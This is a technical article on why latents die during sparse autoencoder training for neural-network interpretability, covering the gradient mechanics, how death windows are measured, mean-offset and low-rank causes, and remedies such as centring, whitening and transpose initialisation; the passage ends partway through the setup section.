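# Dead latents in sparse autoencoder training: prevention, revival, library defaults and diagnosis by coding agents

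## Sparse autoencoders and what it means for a latent to die

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network with one wide hidden layer. It learns to reconstruct the internal activations of another network while allowing only a few of its hidden units to be active on any one input. Each hidden unit is called a latent (many papers say "feature" or "neuron") and has a direction in the other network's activation space. The full set of these directions is the SAE's dictionary. Interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks compute internally, train SAEs because many of the directions match something a person can recognise, such as text in Arabic script or mentions of one particular bridge. Some latents stop firing during training, or never start. These are called dead latents, and they do not learn because a latent has to fire to learn.

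### Why researchers train sparse autoencoders

Single neurons are a poor unit for analysing a neural network because one neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap a little. The overlap causes limited interference as long as few concepts are present at once.

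If that is right, interpreting an activation vector means finding the handful of directions that add up to it, out of a set larger than the number of dimensions. This problem has more unknowns than equations, and only sparsity makes it solvable. It is known in the older literature as sparse dictionary learning. An SAE approximates the solution with less compute by replacing an iterative search for each input with a single pass through an encoder. Bricken and colleagues tried stronger classical methods and settled on the SAE partly because it scales to billions of inputs. They also worried that a stronger method might recover structure that the network itself cannot access.

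They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. The month before, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) had reported latents that were on average more interpretable than neurons, according to automated scoring. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from the AI company Anthropic, and found latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, security holes in code and deception. The method has since spread beyond language modelling. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) applies it to a forecasting network, and *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) applies it to the vectors that a medical search system uses to compare texts.

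### The equations

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard SAE, which they take over from Bricken and colleagues, as an encoder followed by a decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $x$ is one activation vector of $d$ numbers, read from the network at one token (a word or piece of a word). The SAE has $n$ latents, and $n$ is usually far larger than $d$. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has $n$ rows, and row $w_i$ determines which inputs excite latent $i$. The vector $b_{\text{enc}}$ holds one bias $b_i$ per latent. The input bias $b_{\text{pre}}$ has $d$ entries and is shared by all latents; the SAE subtracts it before encoding and adds it back after decoding. Latent $i$ has the pre-activation $a_i = w_i \cdot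 (x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_i$, and it fires when $a_i > 0$. ReLU replaces negative pre-activations with zero, so $z$ is a list of $n$ activations, each zero or positive. Column $v_i$ of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is latent $i$'s direction in the dictionary, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of $x$.

Training minimises, on average over inputs,

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

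The first term is the squared length of the residual $e = x - \hat{x}$, the part of the input that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of all the activations times a coefficient $\lambda$ that the researcher has to tune. The penalty is a substitute for L0, the average number of latents active per input. The researcher wants L0 to be small, but gradient descent can't minimize it directly because it is a count, and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The L1 penalty also shrinks every activation toward zero, including the useful ones.

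It also has a loophole. Halve all the activations, double the lengths of the decoder columns, and the reconstruction is unchanged while the penalty drops by half. Bricken and colleagues close the loophole by holding every column at unit length. Templeton and colleagues instead multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its column. Their SAEs had an L0 below 300, so in the largest, with about 34 million latents, fewer than one latent in 100,000 was active on a typical token. (Other designs drop the penalty and build the sparsity into the activation rule, as TopK does by keeping only the $k$ largest latents.)

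### Why a silent latent stays silent

For a single input, the chain rule gives the gradient of the loss with respect to latent $i$'s own weights:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_i} = -2\,z_i\,e$$

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = \mathbf{1}[a_i > 0]\,\big(\lambda - 2\,e \cdot v_i\big)\,(x - b_{\text{pre}})$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[a_i > 0]$ equals 1 when the latent fires and 0 otherwise. The gradient for the bias $b_i$ is the second expression without its last factor. In the middle bracket, $\lambda$ pushes a live latent's activation down, and any part of the residual that lies along $v_i$ pushes it up.

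On an input where the latent is silent, $z_i$ and the indicator are both zero, so all of these gradients are zero. If the latent is silent on a whole batch, its batch gradient is exactly zero, however large the residual is and even if the batch is full of inputs that direction $v_i$ would reconstruct well. The weighted penalty that Templeton and colleagues use does not help, because its gradient with respect to $v_i$ also has $z_i$ as a factor.

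A latent that is silent on one batch may fire on the next. But if its pre-activation is negative on all the training data, it can recover only when a parameter other than its own weights changes. The only such parameter in $a_i$ is the input bias $b_{\text{pre}}$, which still receives gradient from the residual and the live latents. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) tested this on synthetic activations in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*. When they froze the input bias, latents with permanently negative pre-activations stayed dead for the whole run. When they trained it, these latents recovered slowly, and some were still dead after two million steps. Under TopK, a latent with a positive pre-activation can also be silent because others outrank it, and it can recover if the live latents' pre-activations shrink.

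Templeton and colleagues leave $b_{\text{pre}}$ out of their encoder, so a latent's pre-activation is just $w_i \cdot x + b_i$. By the same reasoning, the gradient cannot revive a latent in that design if it is inactive on all the data.

A latent's weights can keep moving for a while after its gradient falls to zero. Most SAE recipes use the optimiser Adam, which steps along a running average of past gradients and divides by a running measure of their size. *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* (2023), a study of a different kind of sparse network, logged the updates that dead neurons received. These were largest under Adam, smaller under gradient descent with momentum, and zero under plain gradient descent. *Dynamics of Stochastic Momentum with Sparse Updates in High Dimensions* (2026) describes the same effect as drift along stale gradients. With the settings that Gao and colleagues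 use (decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999), the drift after a latent's last firing adds up to roughly nine times its last update, nearly all of it within 50 steps. After that the weights stop moving. The drift follows the direction of the last gradients, which may make the latent even less likely to fire again.

*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) goes further and treats stale momentum as a root cause of dead latents. It claims that momentum builds up while a latent is silent, then produces an outsized update when the latent fires again. Momentum does not build up this way in Adam's equations, because the running average of gradients decays when no gradient arrives. The update can still be outsized, because the running average of squared gradients in the denominator decays too. After a long silence, the first new gradient moves each weight by about three times the learning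 rate, while a steady gradient would move it by the learning rate. The paper also reports that switching to SparseAdam, a variant of Adam for sparse gradients, substantially reduced the rate at which latents died.

### How long a silence counts as death

No finite sample can show that a latent will never fire, so every count of dead latents depends on a window of tokens. A latent is dead over a window of $W$ tokens if $z_i = 0$ on all of them. Gao and colleagues use a window of 10 million tokens during training, following Templeton and colleagues, who checked a sample of that size at the end. That window is about 2,441 training steps at a batch size of 4,096 tokens, but about 76 steps at the 131,072 tokens per batch that Gao and colleagues mostly used.

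The choice of $W$ changes the answer a great deal. Let $p$ be a latent's density, the fraction of tokens on which it fires. If firings are independent of one another, the probability of silence throughout the window is

$$(1-p)^W \approx e^{-pW}$$

A latent that fires on average once in 5 million tokens has $pW = 0.4$ over a window of 2 million tokens, so it is silent with probability about 67%. Over 10 million tokens, $pW = 2$ and the probability falls to about 14%. Of 1,000 such latents, all of them working, about 670 would count as dead over the shorter window and about 135 over the longer one.

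Published windows differ by more than that. Bricken and colleagues looked back over 12,500 steps at a batch size of 8,192, or about 102 million activation vectors, in which the same latent would almost certainly fire. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which evaluates SAEs on artificial data, uses a window of one million samples, in which the latent would have an 82% chance of never firing. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) sets the window in steps, 100 for its GPT-2 runs and 1,000 for the larger model Mistral. At a batch size of 4,096, 100 steps cover only about 410,000 tokens. Work on explaining medical retrieval instead counts a latent as dead if it never fires on the training corpus or the training queries. Dead-latent percentages are therefore hard to compare unless their windows are reported.

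Firings are also probably not independent, because a latent for a rare topic tends to fire several times in one document and then not for a long while. If firings come in clusters of four, a latent that fires on average once in 5 million tokens has about a 61% chance of staying silent through 10 million. Shuffling the activations over a dataset much larger than the window, as Bricken and colleagues did, brings the draws closer to independent. Even with independent draws, silence over 10 million tokens shows only, with 95% confidence, that the latent fires less often than about once in 3.3 million tokens.

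The count can also be too low, because it misses latents that fire occasionally but serve no purpose. Bricken and colleagues plotted latent densities on a logarithmic scale and often saw two peaks. In one run, the peaks were around $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-7}$. Almost all the latents they examined in the higher-density group were interpretable, and almost none in the lower-density group were. A latent with a density of $10^{-7}$ fires about ten times in a window of 102 million tokens, so it counts as alive, though Bricken and colleagues consider such latents effectively dead. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who replicated their work on another one-layer model, found no dead latents. But more than half of his latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and a single input activated 95% of these at once. *SynthSAEBench* reports the opposite error at low L0, where some latents counted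 as dead in its window did fire occasionally. It interprets them as a sign that training had settled into a poor solution.

A density histogram separates these cases much better than a single percentage does. The window still matters during training, because many revival methods act on the latents it marks as dead. Gao and colleagues note that a latent firing once in 10 million tokens counts as dead in their runs and receives a corrective push, so $10^{-7}$ is roughly a floor on density.

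### What dead latents cost

Each dead row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ takes as much computation per token as a live one, because the encoder has to compute every pre-activation to determine which latents fire. Gao and colleagues wrote special code to skip the zeros everywhere else. After that, the encoder's forward pass was the only dense computation left, and it made up much of the total.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and the largest is the usual historical example of dead latents. The share of dead latents was roughly 2% with 1 million latents, 35% with 4 million and 65% with 34 million, which left about 12 million alive in the largest SAE. It had eight times as many latents as the middle one, but only a little over four times as many live ones.

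Dead latents reduce the range of concepts a dictionary covers. Templeton and colleagues took lists of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and compared how often each word occurs in text with whether the dictionary had a latent for it. In all three SAEs, a concept reached an even chance of having its own latent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The live count, rather than the nominal size, predicted coverage. On that pattern, 34 million live latents would have covered concepts almost three times rarer than 12 million did. Three dictionaries are limited evidence for that extrapolation, and the rarer concepts would probably also have needed more training data.

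The 65% figure may count some rare but healthy latents as dead. If the largest dictionary reached concepts that occur about once in 12 million tokens, a latent that fired only on such a concept would have about a 43% chance of staying silent through a 10-million-token sample. The published percentages are not enough to determine how many, if any, of the 22 million latents counted as dead were healthy.

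Smaller dictionaries have the same problem. Simon and colleagues note that a dictionary of 32,000 latents with 70% dead can represent at most 9,600 concepts, and that the remaining latents may each have to represent several, which is the mixing that the SAE was supposed to undo. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures, with substantially worse reconstruction. When they used countermeasures, 7% were dead in a dictionary of 16 million. More recently, in *Explanations that Transfer*, an SAE with 9,216 latents on embeddings from Google's Gemini had 29% dead with 64 active latents per input and 4% with 256, before a loss was added to revive them.

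## Checking the activations before training: mean offset and low rank

The share of latents that die depends heavily on which model supplies the activations. Simon and colleagues (ICML 2026) trained SAEs with the same configuration on language, vision, protein and genomic models. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. The share also varies by layer. In ESM3, a protein language model, it fell from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

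In the layers with many dead latents, a few activation dimensions held large, nearly constant values on every token. Most of the latents were already dead in the untrained SAE, which disproved Simon and colleagues' initial suspicion that these dimensions slowly broke training by corrupting the gradients or distorting the loss. A researcher can therefore find the problem on one batch of activations before training.

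### How a mean offset silences latents at the start

Suppose one activation dimension is always close to 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. At initialisation, each encoder row is a random vector of length one and all biases are zero. If a latent's weight on the large dimension is +0.01, that dimension adds about 10 to the pre-activation on every token, while the other dimensions typically change it by only about 1, so the latent fires on every token. If the weight is −0.01, the latent never fires. The other dimensions affect whether a latent fires only if its weight on the large dimension is very near zero.

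The same split works for any activations. Let $\mu$ be the average activation vector. With zero biases, latent $i$'s pre-activation is

$$a_i = \underbrace{w_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{signal}}$$

The shift is identical for every token and depends only on the random draw of $w_i$. The signal varies with the input. In $d$ dimensions, the projection of a random unit vector onto a fixed vector is approximately Gaussian, with a standard deviation equal to the fixed vector's length divided by $\sqrt{d}$. Across latents, then, the shifts have a standard deviation of $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}$. The signal has a typical standard deviation of $\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$, where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each activation dimension. The ratio of the two is the outlier severity:

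$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

The dimension $d$ cancels, so $\gamma$ can be compared directly between AlphaFold3, with 384 dimensions, and a network with 4,096. $\gamma$ also doesn't depend on how the offset is spread across dimensions, so one dimension with a mean of 1,000 gives the same $\gamma$ as ten with a mean of 316 each.

A latent counts as always negative if its shift is so low that the signal cannot lift it above zero on any of $N$ tokens. For a Gaussian signal, the level that one token in $N$ is expected to exceed is $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$ standard deviations, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With $N = 100{,}000$, $C$ is about 4.26. Latents whose shift lies more than $C$ signal deviations below zero are dead, and since the shifts are themselves Gaussian, the expected share is

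$$P(\text{always negative}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

A TopK SAE sets a higher bar, because a latent also has to rank among the $k$ largest of $n$ pre-activations on at least one token. When $\gamma$ is large, the shifts differ so much more between latents than the signal can move any one of them that nearly the same $k$ latents win on every token. The bar is then roughly the shift that only a fraction $k/n$ of latents exceed, which lies $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/n)$ standard deviations above zero. Replacing zero by this bar in the derivation gives

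$$P(\text{never in the top } k) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

With $\gamma = 8$, $N = 100{,}000$, $k = 64$ and $n = 8{,}192$, $C/\gamma$ is 0.53, so $\Phi(-0.53)$, or about 30%, of latents are negative on every token. The cutoff for the top 64 of 8,192 is 2.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the second formula gives $\Phi(2.42 - 0.53)$, or about 97%, as the share of latents that never rank in the top 64. That includes the 30% that are always negative. The other 67% have a positive pre-activation on some tokens, but stronger latents always fill the top 64. Only about 240 of the 8,192 latents ever activate.

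Both rates climb quickly and then level off. With the same $N$, $k$ and $n$, the formulas give:

| Outlier severity γ | Always negative | Never in the top k (includes always negative) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.01% | 3% |
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| 30 | 44% | 99% |
| no limit | 50% | 99.2% |

The ceiling of 50% arises because, under an extreme offset, a latent's fate depends only on whether its weights happen to point with the mean or against it. The 99.2% is $1 - k/n$: only the 64 best-aligned latents ever fire. (The entry for $\gamma = 1$ in the last column is rough, because the fixed bar is a good approximation only above a $\gamma$ of about 3.)

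### How well the formulas hold

Simon and colleagues first tested the formulas on synthetic activations whose offset they could set. Each activation had 50 dimensions and was a sum of 5 out of 100 known directions, plus a constant in one dimension. Dead latents always increased with $\gamma$, and the always-negative rate closely followed its predicted curve. Changing $\sigma$ while holding $\mu$ fixed produced the same curves as changing $\mu$, so the rates depended only on the ratio.

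For real activations, they computed $\gamma$ and the initial death rate at 454 combinations of model and layer, drawn from 19 models. The rank correlation between the two was 0.82 for always-negative latents and 0.89 for latents that never reached the top $k$. These are strong results because no parameters were fitted. The evidence is a little weaker than 454 independent points would provide, because neighbouring layers of a network resemble each other and the models are unevenly represented, with 47 points from ESM3 and one from AlphaFold3. The results also cover only untrained SAEs.

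The correlations depend on how $\gamma$ is measured. Some networks, especially vision models, produce tokens of very different overall size. This inflates $\sigma$ more than $\mu$ and makes $\gamma$ look too small, even though multiplying a token by a constant does not change which latents rank highest on it. Simon and colleagues therefore apply LayerNorm to each token before computing $\gamma$, which brings all tokens to a common scale. For the vision model DINOv3-7B, this raised $\gamma$ by a median factor of 5.3, and by a factor of 16.9 in one layer. Without LayerNorm, the correlation within that model was −0.61, which has the wrong sign. LayerNorm made little difference for ESM3.

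The derivation's weakest assumption is that the signal is Gaussian. Real activations can have heavier tails, so a rare token may lift a latent much further than 4.26 standard deviations. In layer 29 of ESM3, the largest signal among 100,000 tokens was typically 8 standard deviations, so latents that the formula counts as dead occasionally fired. Layers with $\gamma$ between about 5 and 15, in ESM3 and its smaller relative ESM2-650M, had 5–15% fewer always-negative latents than the formula predicts. One warning sign that is quick to compute is the excess kurtosis of the activation dimensions, a measure of tail weight that is zero for a Gaussian. The formula is close when the excess kurtosis is below about 0.3, but above that its prediction is better read as an upper bound.

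### Why training does not undo the damage in time

Always-negative latents can come back only if the input bias $b_{\text{pre}}$ learns the mean and cancels the shift, and it learns very slowly.

Latents that lose the TopK competition recover much sooner. At $\gamma = 20$, most of them returned within about 200,000 steps, even with the bias frozen. The latents best aligned with the mean initially fire on every token, and their activations grow until together they reconstruct the mean. Their activations then shrink, which lowers the threshold for entering the top $k$ and lets other latents in. The shrinking activations also push some live latents below zero, where they join the always-negative group. At $\gamma = 20$, these new deaths offset half of the revivals. From $\gamma = 30$ upwards they offset nearly all of them, so the total number of dead latents looks flat even though many latents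 are dying and reviving.

Meanwhile, the bias moves slowly towards the mean. With $\gamma$ at 5 or less, it covered about 99% of the distance within 200,000 steps. With $\gamma$ at 20, it had covered about 90% after 2 million steps. With $\gamma$ at 30 or more, it had covered only 50–70% by then, and 75–90% of the latents were still dead.

Simon and colleagues trace the delay to two causes. First, an encoder weight is multiplied by the input, so when the mean is large, a tiny change in the weight has a large effect, whereas the bias itself has to move the full distance to the mean. This disadvantage remained even when every parameter took steps of equal size. Second, the live latents learn the mean first, and once they reconstruct it, little residual remains to update the bias. At $\gamma = 20$, the bias reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps when they froze all the weights and trained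 only the bias, but 87% after a million steps when the latents were learning too.

The bias takes even longer to reach the mean in real networks, because their activations are larger in absolute terms. In AlphaFold3, ESM3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, it had moved less than 0.3% of the way after 100,000 steps. By a rough calculation, Adam moves a parameter with a steady gradient by about 100 in that many steps at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, the highest in the study's sweep. But AlphaFold3's mean activation vector has a length of about 80,000, concentrated in a few dimensions.

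So $\gamma$ predicts how many latents start dead, and the raw size of the mean governs how long they stay dead. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15, and both started with about 98% of latents dead. The mean in the ESM3 layer is 160 times smaller. After equal training, ESM3 was down to 83% and AlphaFold3 was still at 98%. (The study's figures for AlphaFold3 after training differ from run to run, which is how 72% and 98% can both appear in it.)

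The AuxK loss trains dead latents to reconstruct the residual, but the version that Simon and colleagues used passes them through a ReLU first, so a latent with a negative pre-activation gets no gradient from it. They guessed that AuxK might make the bias learn faster, but the bias curves with and without it nearly coincide. AuxK does give a gradient to latents with positive pre-activations that are too small to be selected, which keeps them from falling below zero when the selection threshold drops. For $\gamma$ between roughly 5 and 20, this prevents most of the new deaths. At 30 and above it no longer does, and most of the always-negative latents there were dead from the start.

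However, in one of their own synthetic runs at $\gamma = 40$, AuxK brought the number of dead latents close to zero after about 800,000 steps. In a sweep at the same $\gamma$, it left more than 84% dead at every learning rate except the highest. AuxK can apparently work at high $\gamma$, but it seems slow and sensitive to the learning rate.

### Subtracting the mean

The direct remedy is to set $b_{\text{pre}} = \mu$ before the first step, so that training doesn't have to move the bias there. The pre-activation becomes $w_i \cdot (x - \mu) + b_i$, which no longer contains the shift. This mean-centring adds no computation during training because the SAE subtracts $b_{\text{pre}}$ anyway.

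At initialisation, centring cut the share of dead latents from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, with no auxiliary loss. The benefit lasted through training. At layer 24 of ESM3, where $\gamma$ is about 8, the uncentred SAE finished with around 75% of its latents dead, AuxK levelled off at about 25%, and the centred SAE stayed near zero. Centring made little difference on GPT-2 and the Pythia language models, whose $\gamma$ is low, as the theory predicts. This probably explains why researchers who worked only on language models could treat centring as optional.

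Simon and colleagues used synthetic data, where the true directions are known, to check whether the extra live latents were useful. At $\gamma = 40$, the average cosine similarity between each true direction and the most similar learned one was 0.97 with centring and 0.38 without. Centring also reduced the reconstruction error by a factor of about ten. It made the learning rate matter less, with fewer than 6% of latents dead over a hundredfold range of rates.

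On ESM3 they counted how many of 187 known biological concepts, taken from a curated protein database, had at least one latent that predicted them well (an F1 score above 0.7):

| Latents in the dictionary | Concepts found without centring | Concepts found with centring |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

An SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100 concepts with centring, while one with 8,192 latents captured only 73 without it. This is less surprising given that the centred SAE probably had more live latents, despite its smaller dictionary. In a comparable run with more latents active per input, the uncentred SAE had only about 1,400 live latents. The concept counts come from one layer of one model, and the researchers had chosen the concepts because latents in a related model could already predict them to some degree. The counts are therefore good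 evidence for comparing SAEs with and without centring, but they don't reliably show how much of protein biology an SAE recovers.

The death count alone is not enough to judge preprocessing. In the same experiments, rescaling every token with LayerNorm, another common preprocessing step, reduced dead latents on ESM3 to about 20%, but the resulting SAE captured fewer concepts than the one trained on unprocessed activations.

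The choice of centre can also matter. The ordinary average worked well on 15 of the 19 models. On the other four, two vision models and two versions of the language model ModernBERT, a few tokens with enormous activations pulled the average away from most tokens. Centring on that average raised the initial death rate on three of the four. In layer 16 of ModernBERT, 55% of latents were dead without centring, 89% with the average subtracted, and none with the geometric median subtracted. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the tokens, and it tolerates extreme values in up to half of them. Simon and colleagues estimate it from 500 tokens. OpenMOSS's *Sparse Autoencoder (SAE)*, the documentation of a library for training SAEs, also recommends the geometric median for the initial bias.

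Centring the activations helps at the start of training, but latents can still die later. With an L1 coefficient of 0.1, a centred ReLU SAE trained on Stable Diffusion 3.5 activations began with no dead latents and ended with about 80% dead.

### When the activations have low rank

Centring failed on one of the middle layers that Simon and colleagues used for training, which came from Evo1, a model trained on DNA sequences. It reduced dead latents at initialisation from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training. The latents still dead after centring were all losing the TopK competition, and none were always negative.

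The cause is that a few directions hold most of the variance. Principal component analysis (PCA) rotates activations into uncorrelated directions, ordered by how much they vary, and in Evo1, 4 of the 4,096 directions hold 99% of the variance. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, latent $i$'s pre-activation has variance $w_i^\top \Sigma\, w_i$. When a few directions dominate $\Sigma$, the latents that point along them vary widely and rank highest, while the rest barely vary. The live latents in Evo1 had 2.9 times the median variance of the dead ones. Variance doesn't fully determine which latents survive, though. A latent with moderate variance never outranks a higher-variance one that follows the same pattern, because both peak on the same tokens, but a latent with even less variance can survive by peaking on different tokens.

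Effective rank puts a number on this. With $\lambda_j$ the variance along the $j$-th principal direction and $p_j = \lambda_j / \sum_m \lambda_m$ its share of the total,

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j\Big)$$

If all $d$ directions vary equally, the effective rank is $d$. For Evo1 it is about 3. Simon and colleagues suggest that centring is not enough when the effective rank falls below about 2% of $d$. Their data support using this threshold as a screen, but some layers below it have few dead latents after centring. They list the worst layer of each of the 19 models, and eight of those layers fall below the threshold. After centring, more than 20% of latents were still dead in five of the eight, but 2.3% or less were dead in the other three. In the listed layers above the threshold, no more than 1% were dead.

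PCA whitening removes the imbalance. It subtracts the mean, rotates the activations into the principal directions and divides each direction by its standard deviation:

$$\tilde{x} = D^{-1/2} E^\top (x - \mu)$$

Here the columns of $E$ are the principal directions and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds their variances. After whitening, every direction has variance 1, so no random encoder row starts with an advantage. Dead latents at initialisation fell to zero on every model in the suite. On Evo1, a partial correction that raised each variance to the power 0.4 was enough to eliminate them. This shrinks a thousandfold difference in variance to about sixteenfold. Rescaling the original dimensions individually, without the rotation, only reduced dead latents from 73% to 49%, because it leaves the correlations between dimensions in place.

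Simon and colleagues note that their remedy changes the loss, so that an error in a direction that used to carry a thousandth of the variance now counts as much as an error in a major one. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025) avoids this by feeding whitened activations to the SAE but reversing the whitening on its output before computing the reconstruction error. Both methods give the same number of dead latents at initialisation, because the loss has no effect until training starts. It is an open question whether Evo1's latents would stay alive through training with the loss on the unwhitened activations.

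Whitening can also make single latents better classifiers while worsening reconstruction. Sarawatula and Klindt trained SAEs on the language models Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. In TopK SAEs, whitening raised the accuracy of classifying texts with a single latent from 0.754 to 0.809 but lowered the share of variance explained from 0.837 to 0.794. ReLU SAEs showed similar changes and also did better on two tests of whether latents separate concepts, where TopK SAEs showed no significant gain. Sarawatula and Klindt suspect that whitening makes the SAE use capacity on directions that are mostly noise.

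Active Subspace Initialization (ASI), from *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, leaves the data and the loss alone and changes only the starting weights. It finds the top $d_{\text{init}}$ principal directions of the centred activations, places them as columns in a matrix $V$, and projects the random decoder onto them:

$$W_{\text{dec}} \leftarrow V V^\top W_{\text{dec}}, \qquad W_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{dec}}^\top$$

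Every latent then begins in the part of the space where the activations vary most. The method is designed for the outputs of attention layers, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. On one such layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 latents and 50 active per input, an ordinary TopK SAE ended with about 16,100 dead latents, AuxK with 55 and ASI with 4. ASI also had the lowest reconstruction error. With a million latents, ASI alone left more dead latents than AuxK but still reconstructed better. Getting from 87% dead to under 1% required both ASI and the SparseAdam optimiser.

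ASI helped little on the residual stream, the running sum that passes from layer to layer, where the variance is spread more evenly. It also did little or nothing when training began with many active latents per input and reduced the number later. In runs that spent a long time with many active latents, the latents drifted out of the subspace. On Evo1, ASI failed at its usual setting of 768 directions, because a subspace that size still contains the few dominant directions. Only a $d_{\text{init}}$ of 1 or 2 gave a low death rate, which means starting the whole dictionary on a line or in a plane. Whitening is the better choice for activations that extreme.

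It is less clear why latents die on attention outputs. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* reports a strong correlation between low effective rank and dead latents across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, but does not establish the mechanism. The effective rank of these outputs is about 60% of $d$, far above the 2% at which centred SAEs started to fail in Simon and colleagues' study. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because *Dimensional Collapse* calculates effective rank from standard deviations, while Simon and colleagues use variances. For 100 directions, one with a standard deviation of 10 and the rest with 1, the effective rank is about 88 using standard deviations and about 20 using variances. Attention outputs would probably still be above 2% if measured with variances.

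A mean offset may be part of the explanation. The SAEs in the attention study started with zero biases and did not subtract a mean before encoding, so any offset in the attention outputs affected them in full. Rank is not the only factor, even within Llama-3.1-8B. The residual streams at layers 15 and 23 have almost equal effective ranks (3,611 and 3,634 out of 4,096), yet in SAEs with 32,768 latents and 32 active per input, 46% of latents died at layer 15 and 0.3% at layer 23. Centring those activations and retraining would take little compute and would show how much the mean contributes.

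### Checks to run on one batch

These checks need about 100,000 tokens from the layer in question, drawn from many documents, and no training.

1. Apply LayerNorm to each token and compute $\gamma$. Above about 3, an uncentred TopK SAE will probably start with most of its latents dead. Record the length of the raw mean as well, because it shows how hopeless it would be to wait for the bias.
2. Compute the average and the geometric median of the raw activations. If they differ noticeably in length or direction, a few extreme tokens are distorting the average. Set $b_{\text{pre}}$ to the geometric median in any case.
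3. Build the SAE with the planned number of latents and the planned $k$, leave it untrained, and run the tokens through it. Count the latents that never fire, and separate those that are always negative from those that are only outranked. This count needs no Gaussian assumption. In the tests by Simon and colleagues it levelled off at around 100,000 tokens.
4. If more than about 5% are still dead after centring, compute the effective rank from the variances. Below 2% of $d$, whiten the activations. A sample with few tokens per dimension makes the effective rank look too low, which hardly matters at a 2% cut-off but would blur the difference between 60% and 90%.
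5. For attention outputs, consider ASI even if the untrained SAE looks healthy. In Llama-3.1-8B, with 4,096 dimensions, any $d_{\text{init}}$ from 256 to 2,048 worked. OpenMOSS suggests starting at about half of $d$, the top of that range, and adjusting it to the effective rank.

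## Setting up the run: initial weights, learning rate and sparsity schedule

Once the activations are centred, the number of latents that stay alive depends mostly on the starting weights and biases, the learning rate, and how quickly the run becomes sparse. Many of the values in use come from two sets of Anthropic lab notes, the *Circuits Updates* of April 2024 and January 2025. In both, the team says it did not ablate every choice by retraining with only that choice changed. Other groups have since tested a few separately. For the rest, the only evidence is that the recipe worked as a whole.

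### Starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder

Most recent recipes draw the decoder columns in random directions and copy them into the encoder:

$$W_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{dec}}^\top$$

Each latent then starts out detecting the same direction that it writes. The copy happens only once, and after that training updates the two matrices separately, so they can diverge.

Initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder helps keep latents active because of its effect on early gradients. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, a gradient step raises a live latent's pre-activation when the residual has a positive component along its decoder column $v_i$, and lowers it when that component is negative. Early in training the reconstruction is usually small, so the residual is close to the input $x$. If the encoder direction $w_i$ and $v_i$ are independent and random, the sign of $w_i \cdot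 x$ gives almost no information about the sign of $v_i \cdot x$. On about half the tokens where the latent fires, its output therefore makes the reconstruction worse, and the gradient step lowers its pre-activation. With the transpose, $v_i \cdot x$ is positive whenever the latent fires (assuming zero biases), so the step raises its pre-activation each time.

Initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder is the best-supported choice in the setup, and it adds no training compute. Gao and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 with 2 million latents, 32 of them active per input. They attribute most of the reduction in dead latents to the combination of transpose initialization and the AuxK loss. With either or both, the number of dead latents spiked early and then generally fell. In a smaller dictionary of 131,072 latents, transpose initialization also lowered reconstruction error substantially.

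Initializing the encoder and decoder as transposes of each other is not enough to prevent dead latents on difficult activations. The TopK SAEs in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* used this initialization without an auxiliary loss. On three attention layers of Llama-3.1-8B, between 15% and 94% of their latents died, depending on the layer, dictionary size and number of active latents.

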